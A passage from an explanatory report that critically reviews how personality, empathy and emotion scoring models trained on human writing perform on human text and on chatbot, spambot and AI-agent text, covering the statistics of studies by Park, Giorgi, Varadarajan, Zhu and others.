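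Predicted scores might still carry information about conduct, because real scoring models use thousands of features and no prompt controls them all. But a company's training also influences vocabulary, tone and topics across the board, so we can't assume that the remaining features reflect conduct. Real instructions to be polite may also change more than phrases. A chatbot told to be kind may become more considerate, so that its score and conduct rise together. To find out how much the score depends on conduct, researchers would need chatbots in which polite wording and considerate conduct vary separately, as in the table.

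The brusque chatbot's score of 3.8 reflects the company's request for a polite-sounding character, but it fails as a measure of how the chatbot treats people. It describes the chatbot's style accurately, though less clearly than "two stock phrases per 100 words". Users' reactions are harder to predict, because some may like the thank-yous and others may find them grating from a system that keeps brushing them off. Only ratings of the complete replies could show how users react.

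## How well the models work on human writing

The Facebook models estimate Facebook users' personalities moderately well. Among Park and colleagues' test users, predicted scores correlated with survey scores at .43 for openness, .42 for extraversion, .37 for conscientiousness, and .35 for both agreeableness and neuroticism. The empathy model's correlation is lower, at .26.

The test conditions were favourable because the test and training users came from the same pool. Correlations tend to be a little lower across a wider range of methods and texts. Moreno, Martínez-Huertas and colleagues (2021), in *Can personality traits be measured analyzing written language?*, combined 23 independent estimates and found average correlations between .26 (agreeableness and neuroticism) and .30 (openness). A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues covered digital traces on social media more broadly. According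 to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, it found correlations of .40 for extraversion, .39 for openness, .35 for conscientiousness, .33 for neuroticism and .29 for agreeableness. Agreeableness, which researchers often report for chatbots, has the lowest or joint lowest correlation in all three sets of results.

### What the correlations amount to

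One way to make a correlation concrete is to pick two people at random and ask how often the model gives the higher prediction to the one with the higher survey score. If both kinds of score follow a bell curve, the chance is

P(correct order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. Guessing gets the order right half the time. The table shows this chance for four models, along with the share of variation explained and the typical size of the error. An error of 1.00 would mean that the model did no better than giving everyone the average score.

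| Model | *r* | Variation explained | Typical error, in standard deviations | Two people in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | .26 | 7% | .97 | 58% |
| Agreeableness | .35 | 12% | .94 | 61% |
| Openness | .43 | 18% | .90 | 64% |
| Age | .83 | 69% | .56 | 81% |

The agreeableness model is only slightly better than no model for judging an individual. Someone who used it to pick the more agreeable of two job applicants would be wrong about four times in ten, even if the questionnaire measured agreeableness perfectly.

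Some of the error comes from the questionnaires. Nearly half of the test users had answered the 20-statement version, which has only four statements per trait. Random error in survey scores lowers the correlation:

observed r = r with an error-free questionnaire × √reliability

where reliability is the share of variation in survey scores that isn't random error. If the reliability were .70, for example, an observed .35 would correspond to .42 with an error-free questionnaire. The model would still leave more than 80 percent of the variation unexplained.

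Park and colleagues also compared the predictions with evidence other than users' own personality questionnaires. Friends had rated 745 of the test users, and some users had reported their life satisfaction, impulsiveness, political views or recent visits to a doctor. The predicted scores agreed with the friends' ratings and were related to the other measures much as survey scores were. They were also fairly stable over six-month intervals. This is good evidence that, for Facebook users, the models detect more than how people tend to answer questionnaires.

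### Why predictions bunch near the average

A model is calibrated if people with a predicted score of 3.8 average 3.8 on the questionnaire. Calibration keeps predictions near the average when the evidence is weak. For example, many people who often write "wonderful" are no more agreeable than anyone else, so a prediction of 4.8 for all of them would be too high.

Suppose survey scores for agreeableness average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.7. About 95 percent of survey scores would lie between 2.2 and 5.0. If the model's predictions have a correlation of .35 with the survey scores, their standard deviation is only .35 × 0.7, or about 0.25, so about 95 percent of them lie between 3.1 and 4.1.

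The model will therefore miss most people with extreme scores. Users who score 5.0 on the questionnaire are two standard deviations above average, but their predicted scores are on average only .35 × 2, or 0.7, standard deviations above the average prediction. One standard deviation of the predictions is about 0.25 points, so these users' average predicted score is about 3.77, barely above the overall average of 3.6.

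On these invented figures, BlenderBot's predicted score of 3.78 would be higher than about 77 percent of Facebook users' predicted scores, but higher than only 60 percent of their survey scores. Comparing a chatbot's predicted score with published questionnaire averages will therefore make the chatbot look more ordinary than comparing it with other predicted scores.

Predictions this weak can still be useful for comparing large groups, because random errors cancel out in an average. The typical error for one person is 0.94 standard deviations, but for the average of 1,000 independently sampled people it is 0.94 / √1,000, or about 0.03. With two groups of that size, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in average agreeableness would be easy to detect.

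Comparing groups by their average predicted scores works only if there is no concept shift between the groups and they have written similar kinds and amounts of text. If a group's slang lowers all its members' predictions by 0.2 standard deviations, the group's average will be 0.2 too low even with a million people. The larger sample makes the average look more precise but doesn't remove the error.

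### Do large language models do better?

A large language model can score personality zero-shot, meaning with instructions but no labelled examples. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to score 1,000 Facebook users from their latest 200 status updates. The users had also completed a 100-item questionnaire. The models' scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at .29 on average, about the same as for models trained for the purpose.

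*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. Participants either spoke whatever came to mind or recorded short daily video diaries, and seven commercial language models scored the transcripts. The scores matched self-reports at least as closely as several benchmarks, including typical ratings by people who know the participant and scores from purpose-built machine learning models. Averaging the scores of all seven models worked best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes.

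The University of Michigan's press release about this research, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do, but also says that the study didn't test this comparison directly. It reports just over 160 participants. With a sample that small, an observed correlation of .40 is compatible with a true value from about .26 to .52.

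Interviews produced a very different result. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 518 people in five earlier studies of adjustment to stress. The participants included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recruited after an injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025, scored each transcript on five traits from 1 to 5. Its highest correlation with the survey scores was .16. Prompting it to reason step by step first made almost no difference.

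GPT-5 mini's scores were also badly calibrated. For conscientiousness and agreeableness, they were off by more than 1.4 points on average. Ignoring the interviews and giving everyone the sample average would have been more accurate, because the average error of that guess can't exceed the standard deviation of the survey scores, which was 1.30 for conscientiousness and 1.13 for agreeableness.

Zhu and colleagues got different results when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. They trained it twice on data from 80 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. The next table compares these results with those for Facebook.

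| Trait | Facebook regression, Park and colleagues | GPT-5 mini without training, Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini after fine-tuning, two runs, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .43 | −.03 | −.09 and −.14 |
| Conscientiousness | .37 | .16 | .69 and .72 |
| Extraversion | .42 | −.09 | .39 and .17 |
| Agreeableness | .35 | .07 | .63 and .63 |
| Neuroticism | .35 | −.03 | .42 and .40 |

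*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) also reports weak results. Di Cursi and colleagues had GPT-4 and four small open models label each of the Big Five traits as present or absent, based on student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. They scored the labels by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the cases in a class and is usually right when it assigns a text to that class. F1 reached .5 for both "present" and "absent" in only 13 of 135 experiments. When the two labels are equally common, coin flipping gets about .5 for both.

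Modest accuracy looks worse in a yes-or-no test than as a correlation. If researchers split both predictions and survey scores at the median, predictions that correlate at .31 with the scores put 60 percent of people in the correct half. Di Cursi and colleagues use about 0.6, the level older systems reached on such tasks, as their benchmark, so those systems may have been about as good as the regressions with correlations around .3. Most of the language models scored below that benchmark.

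### Why the results clash

Some of the disagreement comes from the prompt. In their basic prompt for the open models, Di Cursi and colleagues asked for an evaluation of "the content of the text, not the person", because many models refuse to assess people. The labels, however, describe the person. If an agreeable author writes a paragraph that shows no sign of agreeableness, the model's reasonable answer is counted as wrong. Half of the Reddit posts also had no more than 25 words, which gives a model little evidence under any prompt.

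*Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (Maharjan, 2025) reports that trained models beat GPT-4o, which was not trained for the task, by 45 percent on average on Reddit posts. The prompt described the texts as a person's responses to five questions, but they were posts on subjects the authors had chosen themselves. A prompt that described the posts accurately might have narrowed the gap.

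The interview study's weak results are harder to discount. According to the University of Michigan, Wright and colleagues had the models answer personality questions as each participant would, whereas Zhu and colleagues asked for five trait scores directly. But Zhu (2025) had four language models predict individual questionnaire answers from the same collection of interviews, and Zhu and colleagues describe those results as consistently weak too. Scoring item by item is therefore not enough for good agreement.

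Noise in the survey scores doesn't explain the weak correlations either. The interviewees had answered only two questions per trait, and the estimated reliability of their scores was between .43 and .69. Correcting for this noise raises GPT-5 mini's best correlation only from .16 to about .19.

What people talked about is a more promising explanation, and the one that Zhu and colleagues themselves suggest. The interviewers asked about particular experiences, such as a frightening incident at work, while Wright and colleagues' participants could talk about anything. A firefighter describing a fire may say more about fires than about himself. Other studies also find that the invitation matters:

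- In an experiment by Peters and colleagues with 600 Americans, which Di Cursi and colleagues summarise, GPT-4's estimates correlated at about .44 to .45 with self-reports when the chatbot had set out to assess the user's personality. They were least accurate when it had acted as an ordinary assistant.
- *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports correlations of .38 to .58 for a language model that interviewed people and could follow up on ambiguous answers.
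- Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found that writing prompts designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than generic ones, because people then gave more information relevant to the trait.

Chawota and colleagues also trained models to predict how raters judged the responses. The average correlation was .83, far higher than in the other studies, which predicted self-reports from text. The raters judged the same text the models were given, whereas much of what determines a questionnaire answer never appears in the text. A model can therefore be very good at estimating the impression a text makes but mediocre at estimating its author's survey score.

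On balance, large language models can match the older regressions without any training, and they probably do better when people talk freely or answer well-chosen questions. They aren't reliable enough to trust on a new kind of text without testing them first. The failures involve GPT-4 and small models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### When the text gives the label away

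A high correlation can also be misleading, because a model may use a shortcut to predict the label. Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez showed this in *Text speaks louder* (2025), which Dolan (2025) describes in *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds*. They fine-tuned two neural networks, BERT and RoBERTa, on posts from a personality forum whose users had stated their Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 categories with codes such as INTJ. They then estimated how much each word contributed to a classification.

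The networks had relied heavily on users naming their own type. When the researchers removed the type codes or replaced them with placeholders, accuracy dropped sharply, and many of the words that then mattered most had no clear link to personality theory. On student essays with Big Five labels, the networks' accuracy was moderate, but they relied on more sensible words. "Family" and "home" counted towards agreeableness, and so did "hate" in a sentence about hating it when one's parents have to put up money. That sentence shows consideration for the parents, which a word-counting model would have missed. But many of the influential words in both datasets were about college life and may be poor indicators of personality in other populations.

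A model might also score well by recognising authors. Maharjan's Reddit dataset had about 935,000 posts but only 1,568 authors with Big Five scores, and the analysis treated each post as an independent sample. If posts by the same author were in both the training and the test data, a model could learn that someone who writes about a certain video game in a certain style has a neuroticism score of 80. It would then score that author's other posts accurately without having learned anything about neuroticism. Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2026) prevented this in *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, a study of interviews with about 1,400 older adults, by never including the same participant in both the training and the test data.

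A similar problem may have inflated the fine-tuned results for the stress interviews. Each of the five original studies had its own questions, so a transcript shows which study it came from. If firefighters were on average more conscientious than students, a model could predict conscientiousness fairly well just by detecting which transcripts came from firefighters. If differences between the five groups accounted for a quarter of the variation in conscientiousness, predictions based only on group would reach a correlation of .50.

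Some of Zhu and colleagues' results hint at this. Their fine-tuned model couldn't predict openness, the easiest trait to predict on Facebook, while agreeableness was among its easiest. Their simpler regressions also needed surprisingly little data. One reached .58 for conscientiousness after training on just 82 people, and did worse with 414. Telling five kinds of interview apart takes few examples, whereas the Facebook model needed tens of thousands of people to reach .37. Zhu and colleagues offer a different explanation for the decline, which is that they didn't adjust a penalty on large weights to the sample size. Calculating the correlations separately within each group would help settle the question.

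The same team's earlier paper, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason for caution. Both papers used 518 interviews and the same type of regression on the output of the same OpenAI text encoder. The earlier paper reported correlations of .07 for conscientiousness and .12 for agreeableness, while the later one reported .48 and .45. Each test set had only about 104 people, so chance could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Until someone repeats the analysis on new participants, correlations around .7 are a poor guide to what text reveals about personality.

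### Moving a model to other people and platforms

Models often lose accuracy on writing from a different human population than the one they were trained on. Much of the clearest evidence concerns depression. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained depression classifiers on one social media platform and found that they performed substantially worse on others. The paper also identifies confounding factors that can make a classifier look better than it is when researchers test it only on data from its training dataset.

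In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai and colleagues compared the Facebook language of 868 Black and white Americans, matched on age and gender. Earlier research had linked frequent use of "I" to depression. Rai and colleagues found this link among white participants but not Black participants. This is concept shift, so a model that treats "I" as a sign of depression will make different mistakes in the two groups.

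The models predicted depression poorly in Black participants even when they were trained only on Black participants' language. Models trained on a similar amount of data from white participants worked relatively well for white participants. The features the models used may carry less information about depression in Black participants' posts. If so, reweighting or replacing the training data wouldn't make the predictions accurate, and researchers would need other features or another source of information.

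Personality scoring is also more accurate for some groups than for others. Peters and Matz found that GPT's estimates were more accurate for women and for younger people on several traits. All their participants were Facebook users who had answered the same questionnaire, so the differences were not due to platform. A model's accuracy for a whole sample can be much higher than its accuracy for some of the people in it.

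### Emotion words and felt emotion

Emotion lexicons face a more basic problem, because people don't always name what they feel. Someone can say "I'm happy to help" while feeling irritated, or talk calmly about train times while anxious. *The Language of Well-Being* (Sun, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the same person used more emotion words at times when they reported stronger emotion. For a week, 185 people wore a device that recorded snippets of their everyday speech, and four times a day they reported their positive and negative emotions.

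LIWC's scores for positive and negative emotion words had no significant association with the emotions people reported. This result applies to short samples of speech, and to changes within one person rather than differences between people. There could still be a connection in diaries, where people write about their feelings on purpose, or for classifiers that take context into account. But the result undermines the assumption that counting emotion words in a few lines of conversation shows what the speaker feels, even when the speaker certainly has feelings.

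People wrote or spoke the text in all of these studies, so none of them tests the scorers on machine text. Averaging helps with large groups of people, but researchers can't assume it will help with a chatbot, because a thousand conversations with one chatbot all come from a single system. If training has given the chatbot a habit that the scorer scores incorrectly, the same error will affect every conversation and remain in the average.

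## What ready-made models report about bots and chatbots

Between 2021 and 2025, overlapping groups of researchers, many of them at the University of Pennsylvania and Stony Brook University, ran the Facebook personality model, without retraining it, on Twitter bots, chatbot conversations, hotel reviews, essays and news articles. Except in one study of three chatbots, their main result was that machine text scores like an ordinary person's writing, but its scores vary less from one text to the next than people's do from one person to the next. The researchers take this as evidence that machines express a narrow range of human traits, but several more mundane explanations fit the data at least as well.

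### Twitter spambots

A social spambot is an automated account that tries to pass for a person, usually to advertise something. Giorgi and colleagues compared social spambots with genuine Twitter accounts in two datasets that other researchers had collected. One had 464 bots that advertised products on Amazon, and the other had 2,913 bots that promoted an app called Talnts. Each dataset had as many genuine accounts as bots. Giorgi and colleagues expected the bots to have unusually high or low scores on the 17 attributes they estimated.

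Most of the bots looked ordinary, but they were unusually similar to one another. In the Talnts set, their average predicted age was 28.9, against 23.8 for the genuine users. The standard deviation of predicted age was 2.58 years for the bots and 5.14 for the people, and the bots' gender scores were less than half as spread out as the people's. Personality, sentiment and emotion scores also varied less among the bots. Giorgi and colleagues concluded that most of the bots seemed to be clones of the same "human".

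That may be close to the literal truth. All 2,913 bots promoted one app, and the sample tweets include quotations credited to the novelist Jack Vance and the television character Carrie Bradshaw. Suppose an operator fills every account at random from one stock of such lines. Each account's score then approaches the average of the stock as its tweets pile up:

spread between accounts ≈ spread between single tweets / √(tweets per account)

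The Talnts set has about 450 tweets per account, so accounts filled this way would differ only about a twenty-first as much as single tweets do. People who post 450 tweets don't converge like this, because each has lasting habits and interests. If this explanation is right, the narrow range reflects how someone filled the accounts, and people wrote many of the words. Varadarajan and colleagues, who reused the data in 2025, acknowledge in a footnote that accounts of this kind are a mixture of people, machines and hybrids.

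Giorgi and colleagues also scored 1,000 traditional spambots, which are less carefully disguised as humans. The age model gave some of them negative ages, which is possible because it is a weighted sum with no lower limit. For example, if the constant were 23 and one word had a weight of −200 (both numbers are invented), a person who used the word once in 1,000 words would lose 0.2 years from their estimated age. A bot that repeated an advertisement until the word made up 15 percent of its text would lose 30 years, giving it an estimated age of −7.

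A negative age estimate is obviously wrong, but a personality formula can fail just as badly on the same text and still return a plausible score such as 3.4. In the appendix, the traditional bots' personality scores were less spread out than those of genuine users, although the abstract describes traditional bots as more varied than people.

Another contradiction concerns neuroticism. Giorgi and colleagues describe the social bots' language in the introduction as much more neurotic than that of genuine users, but in the conclusion they list low neuroticism as one of the few ways in which the bots' averages stood out. Their figure doesn't resolve the contradiction, because they label the plot "Neuroticism" but describe the same result in an appendix as a split in emotional stability, the opposite end of the trait. If they plotted emotional stability under the wrong label, high values would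 have looked like high neuroticism. Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023), in *I Slept Like a Baby*, describe the same bots as more emotionally stable than people, so the conclusion is probably right.

The scores worked well for detecting bots. Giorgi and colleagues trained a classifier on the Amazon bots using only the 17 scores and tested it on the Talnts bots, where it reached an F1 of .946, compared with .923 for the best earlier method and .570 for human annotators. Clustering the accounts without labels also worked on the Talnts set (.925) but much less well on the Amazon set (.639). When the researchers made the Amazon set more realistic, with nine people for every bot, clustering did no better than calling every account genuine.

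### Does ChatGPT lack empathy and personality?

In the 2023 study that includes the BlenderBot conversation, five members of a research lab held 63 conversations, 21 each with ChatGPT, GPT-3 and BlenderBot. Giorgi and colleagues averaged the scores for each chatbot, and they describe BlenderBot as high on empathy and agreeableness, GPT-3 as high on empathy but low on agreeableness, and ChatGPT as lacking both empathy and personality.

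The plot shows values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, without an explanation of the method. A common one is

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The researchers may have rescaled the scores so that the lowest chatbot average became 0 and the highest became 1. If three chatbots averaged 3.70, 3.72 and 3.75 on agreeableness, their scores would then become 0, 0.4 and 1. A difference of 0.05 points would fill the whole chart, and the lowest chatbot would appear to have no agreeableness at all. The researchers may instead have set 0 at the lowest single conversation, or used some other rule. But with any rescaling based on the observed scores, a value near 0 means that ChatGPT scored low compared with the other conversations in the study, not that it lacked the trait.

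Giorgi and colleagues' "personality" measure is also narrower than its name suggests. They tried all five traits and kept only agreeableness, because it did best on the test data. A low agreeableness score doesn't mean a lack of personality, and they don't say that GPT-3, which also scored low, lacks personality. Their data show only that ChatGPT's conversations scored lower than BlenderBot's on agreeableness and empathy, as rated by models that had learned from people's whole Facebook histories. A chatbot that answers with explanations instead of small talk could score lower because of its vocabulary alone.

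Crowd workers rated each conversation. Agreeableness alone explained .094 of the variance in overall ratings, and empathy .031. The agreeableness figure implies a correlation of about .33 in size, but with only 63 conversations the true value could easily be anywhere from about .09 to .53. Choosing the best of five traits also tends to inflate the estimate. The tables give only the share of variance, which doesn't show a relationship's direction, so readers can't tell whether more agreeable conversations got better or worse ratings. If raters preferred one of the three chatbots, any score on which that chatbot differed from the others would correlate with the ratings.

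Adding either the agreeableness or the empathy score to an existing automatic measure of conversation quality did not significantly improve predictions of the ratings, though the researchers note that their samples were too small to detect such an improvement. In a second set of 125 conversations, agreeableness explained 4.4% of the variance and empathy explained none.

Their case is stronger for the measures they computed on single replies. One is emotional entropy, or how mixed a reply's emotion words are. Another is emotion matching, the correlation between the emotions in the user's message and those in the reply. A third, language style matching, compares how often the user and the chatbot use function words such as pronouns and articles. If pronouns make up 10 percent of the user's words and 6 percent of the chatbot's, the score for pronouns is 1 − 4/16, or .75.

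On a large public collection of rated replies, the standard measure DialogRPT explained .188 of the variance in how appropriate people found a reply. Adding the three psychological measures raised this to .315. Adding them to BARTScore, another standard measure, raised the figure from .072 to .190. The results on this dataset support Giorgi and colleagues' argument that their measures capture something the existing ones miss. The gain was much smaller on the replies in their own 63 conversations, from .133 to .144 with DialogRPT.

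Two replies illustrate the benefit. A standard measure scores them almost identically, though people found one appropriate and the other not, while their emotion-matching scores differ clearly, at .48 and −.04. Yet over the whole public collection, emotion matching explained only .001 of the variance, and most of the gain came from entropy and style matching. So the evidence favours these two measures, which describe word use rather than anyone's traits. On two further collections, of customer-service tweets and Reddit threads, agreeableness and empathy each explained .001 or less of the variance.

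### Hotel reviews

In the same year, Giorgi and colleagues compared 1,200 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Guests wrote 400 of them, people who had agreed to pretend they had been guests wrote another 400, and ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, generated the rest. The researchers asked ChatGPT for positive reviews of 120 words and chose settings that encourage varied wording.

They scored each review on 13 attributes: age, gender, the Big Five, empathy, and five "behavioral linguistic traits". Earlier researchers had identified these five traits without a questionnaire, by finding groups of words and phrases that tend to vary together across Facebook users. ChatGPT's reviews had a narrower range of scores than the human ones on most of the 13 attributes, and scored higher on openness, emotional stability and empathy.

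The researchers tested the differences with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For any score x, it takes the share of human texts scoring at or below x and the share of machine texts doing so, and then finds the x at which the two shares are furthest apart:

D = largest value of | share of human texts ≤ x − share of machine texts ≤ x |

For agreeableness, D was .24 between ChatGPT's reviews and the guests' reviews, compared with .05 between the guests' reviews and the invented reviews written by humans. But D is sensitive to any difference between two sets of scores. For two bell curves, D is about .16 if they have the same average and one has half the spread of the other. It is also about .16 if they have the same spread and their averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations. The plots are therefore needed to tell whether a significant D reflects low variance.

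D also changed with how the researchers obtained the reviews. For empathy, the difference between GPT-3.5 and real guests was .43 with the varied sampling settings, .55 with the default ones, and .66 when they asked for 20 reviews at once through the website. For GPT-4, also asked for 20 at once, the difference was only .19. If empathy scores reflected a stable characteristic of GPT-3.5, a change in sampling settings shouldn't move them this much.

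The above-human empathy score is hard to reconcile with the chatbot study, which used the same empathy model, shares some of the same researchers, and concluded that ChatGPT lacks empathy. The results don't strictly conflict, since the chatbot study compares ChatGPT with other chatbots in conversation and the other paper compares it with people writing reviews. But ChatGPT can't have both little empathy and a lot of it, so the two results can't both be right as descriptions of the system. It seems more likely that a request for a cheerful review produces words that happen to have positive weights in the empathy model.

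### Counting words in chatbot conversations

Researchers who use LIWC, the collection of psychological word lists, have reached a third conclusion about ChatGPT's empathy. *A Linguistic Comparison between Human and ChatGPT-Generated Conversations* (Sandler, Choung and colleagues, 2024) started with 19,533 short conversations between crowd workers. In each, one person described a situation connected with an emotion, such as hearing noises in the house at night, and the other responded. The researchers then had two copies of GPT-3.5 talk to each other about the same situations.

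ChatGPT's conversations contained more polite and caring words than people's did, and fewer words about conflict. They scored 65 on an index of attention to others, compared with 35 for people's. LIWC computes this index from pronouns, with "you" and "we" raising the score and "I" lowering it. Sandler and colleagues infer that ChatGPT "demonstrated empathy and interest in others through the strategic use of pronouns". A pronoun count is weak evidence of empathy, especially since the two chatbots sometimes confused their roles and answered as the wrong speaker.

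Words for positive emotions made up 2.40 percent of ChatGPT's text and 2.36 percent of people's, while words for negative emotions made up 1.45 and 1.49 percent. Neither difference was significant. The researchers had told the first chatbot which emotion to talk about, which makes the similarity less surprising.

The results differ when nobody assigns an emotion. Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a copy of the discussion site Reddit on which AI agents write the posts. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five of its communities with Reddit communities on the same subjects. Negative emotion words made up 1.0 percent of the agents' posts and 2.9 percent of the human posts, while anger words made up 0.2 percent and 0.9 percent. *MoltNet* (2026), a separate comparison of the two sites, used an LLM judge instead of word lists and also found much less anger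 among agents, particularly in comments.

Because two such different scorers agree, it is fairly safe to say that these agents write less angrily than Reddit users. Much of the rest depends on what the agents post about. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of agents' posts were emotionally neutral, but 44 percent of posts about community life, including greetings and introductions, expressed happiness. An agent will therefore tend to score as happier when introducing itself than when explaining a trading strategy.

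### The claim of too little variance

In 2025 Varadarajan and colleagues studied the spambots and hotel reviews along with two new collections and made low variance their main claim. One new collection has student-style essays in English and Arabic, written by people and by seven language models. The researchers ran the Arabic essays through Google Translate before scoring them. The other new collection, taken from RAID, a benchmark for detecting machine text, pairs human texts of six kinds with texts by GPT-4. Five of the six kinds each have nearly 2,000 human texts and nearly 2,000 by GPT-4.

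The researchers scored all texts on the same 13 measures as the hotel reviews. In plots of agreeableness, the machine scores form a narrower peak than the human ones. For the RAID texts, the researchers also report the statistic D for every measure, and nearly all the differences are significant. But with 2,000 texts on each side, a D of about .04 is enough for significance. For agreeableness, D ranges from .06 for scientific abstracts to .26 for books. As with the hotel reviews, D doesn't show whether the spread or the average differs, and the paper gives no standard deviations.

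The researchers then asked whether the scores could sort texts into human and machine without any labels. An algorithm divided the texts into two clusters, and the researchers labelled the cluster with the larger spread as human. They judged the results by precision (the share of texts labelled machine that really were), recall (the share of machine texts that got the label) and F1, which combines the two:

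F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Half the texts are machine text, so a program that labels every text as machine has a precision of .50, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of .67. The table lists the results with the percentage of texts labeled correctly, which can be calculated from precision, recall and the number of texts in each class.

| Texts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Labelled correctly |
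|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | .75 | .89 | .81 | 80% |
| English essays | .71 | .87 | .78 | 75% |
| Books | .63 | .69 | .66 | 64% |
| News | .58 | .80 | .68 | 61% |
| Hotel reviews | .60 | .58 | .59 | 60% |
| Arabic essays, translated | .58 | .70 | .63 | 60% |
| Wikipedia | .53 | .56 | .54 | 53% |
| Reddit | .50 | 1.00 | .65 | about 50% |
| Scientific abstracts | .48 | .98 | .65 | about 50% |

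The method works well on movie reviews and English essays. It detects some signal in books, news, hotel reviews and translated essays, but misclassifies more than a third of those texts. It labels almost all Reddit texts and abstracts as machine-written.

Reddit is the only part of RAID where the 13 scores had a higher F1 than clustering on 10,000 word frequencies. Varadarajan and colleagues interpret this favourably, suggesting that models trained on social media may carry over better to Reddit. But the method didn't separate people from GPT-4 there at all, even though Reddit is the material most like Facebook posts and one would most expect a real lack of variety in personality to show up there. This failure shows that "the more varied cluster is human" isn't a dependable rule, but it doesn't prove that the scores were alike, since D was .36 for openness.

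The researchers are cautious about using social media models on other kinds of text. They also point out that scoring translated essays assumes people in different cultures express traits the same way.

### Other reasons for a narrow range

Some of the narrowness comes from how researchers generate the text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how far it sticks to the likeliest ones. The probability of choosing a word is proportional to

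(original probability)^(1/T)

If three words have probabilities of .60, .30 and .10, a temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about .78, .20 and .02. As the temperature approaches 0, the model always picks the most likely word, which researchers call greedy decoding. GPT-4 used greedy decoding to write all the RAID texts in Varadarajan and colleagues' study, so two runs with the same prompt would produce essentially the same text. Sandler and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and found different variances for people and ChatGPT in all 118 LIWC categories. They attribute ChatGPT's lower variance partly to that setting. Greedy decoding can't be the whole explanation, because the hotel reviews were generated at a temperature of 1 with penalties for repetition and still varied less than people's.

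A more general problem is that one machine faces a crowd of people. Scores for texts by many authors vary for two reasons:

total variance = variance between authors + variance between texts by the same author

Texts by a single author have no variation between authors. Suppose authors' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and each author's texts vary around that author's average by another 0.20. Scores for texts by many authors then have a standard deviation of √(0.20² + 0.20²), or 0.28, compared with 0.20 for texts by one author. If one person had written all 400 invented hotel reviews, that person would also have seemed to lack psychological variety. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest a related explanation for the poor result for Wikipedia, which is that the human articles also have an averaged voice because many people edit each one.

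A fair comparison would set many people against many chatbots with different instructions. The essays by seven language models come slightly closer to this, and Moltbook comes closer still, since thousands of users set up their own agents, choose the underlying models and write the instructions. Goyal and colleagues found that the site's communities looked alike mainly because a third of the agents posted in more than one of them, compared with 0.5 percent of the Reddit users. Among agents that posted in only one community, the communities were at least as distinct in topic as Reddit's, and individual agents were easier to tell apart than individual people.

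Goyal and colleagues didn't use the personality model. Part of the effect comes from a few extremely prolific agents with odd styles, and human operators may also have shaped some of what the agents wrote. Still, the results make it hard to assume that machine text is inherently uniform.

**Length** affects how extreme the scores are, because one extra word changes the percentages more in a short text than in a long one. If a text has n words, and each has probability p of belonging to a category, chance alone gives the category's share a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). In Sandler and colleagues' data, human conversations averaged 58 words and ChatGPT's averaged 300. They argue that LIWC corrects for this difference by reporting percentages. Percentages make the averages comparable but not the spread, as a rough calculation with positive emotion words shows.

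| | People | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 58 | 300 |
| Average share of positive emotion words | 2.36% | 2.40% |
| Standard deviation observed | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Standard deviation expected from chance | 1.99 | 0.88 |
| Standard deviation left over | 1.65 | 1.79 |

The last row, √(observed² − expected²), removes the variation expected by chance. People's conversations have more observed variation, but after this adjustment the difference reverses slightly. The calculation treats words as independent and gives every conversation the average length. Human conversations varied greatly in length, and accounting for that would make the expected figure for people even higher. So for this category at least, length could account for all of the extra variation among people's conversations.

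Length may also explain why GPT-4's hotel reviews seemed more human than ChatGPT's. They averaged 63 words, about half the average in the main set. When GPT-3.5 wrote similarly short reviews, its age scores also moved closer to people's, with D falling from .38 to .23.

The texts' difference from Facebook posts is a weaker explanation of the gap, because it affects human and machine writing alike. A person's abstract about particle physics is as unlike a status update as GPT-4's is. Varadarajan and colleagues left out recipes, poetry and code as too unlike social media but kept abstracts, news and Wikipedia, where personality scores are hard to interpret whether a person or a machine wrote the text. The difference from Facebook posts would produce a gap only if machines write formally where people don't, for example by leaving slang and emoticons out of a Reddit post.

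The narrow range may still be real. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) represented texts as points in a general-purpose mathematical space unrelated to personality. Machine texts were on average .30 apart and human texts .47. If machine texts resemble each other in most respects, almost any score computed from their words will vary less, whatever it is meant to measure. Similar wording would then be enough to explain the low variance in agreeableness scores, without supposing a shortage of personalities.

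### Telling machines from people without measuring personality

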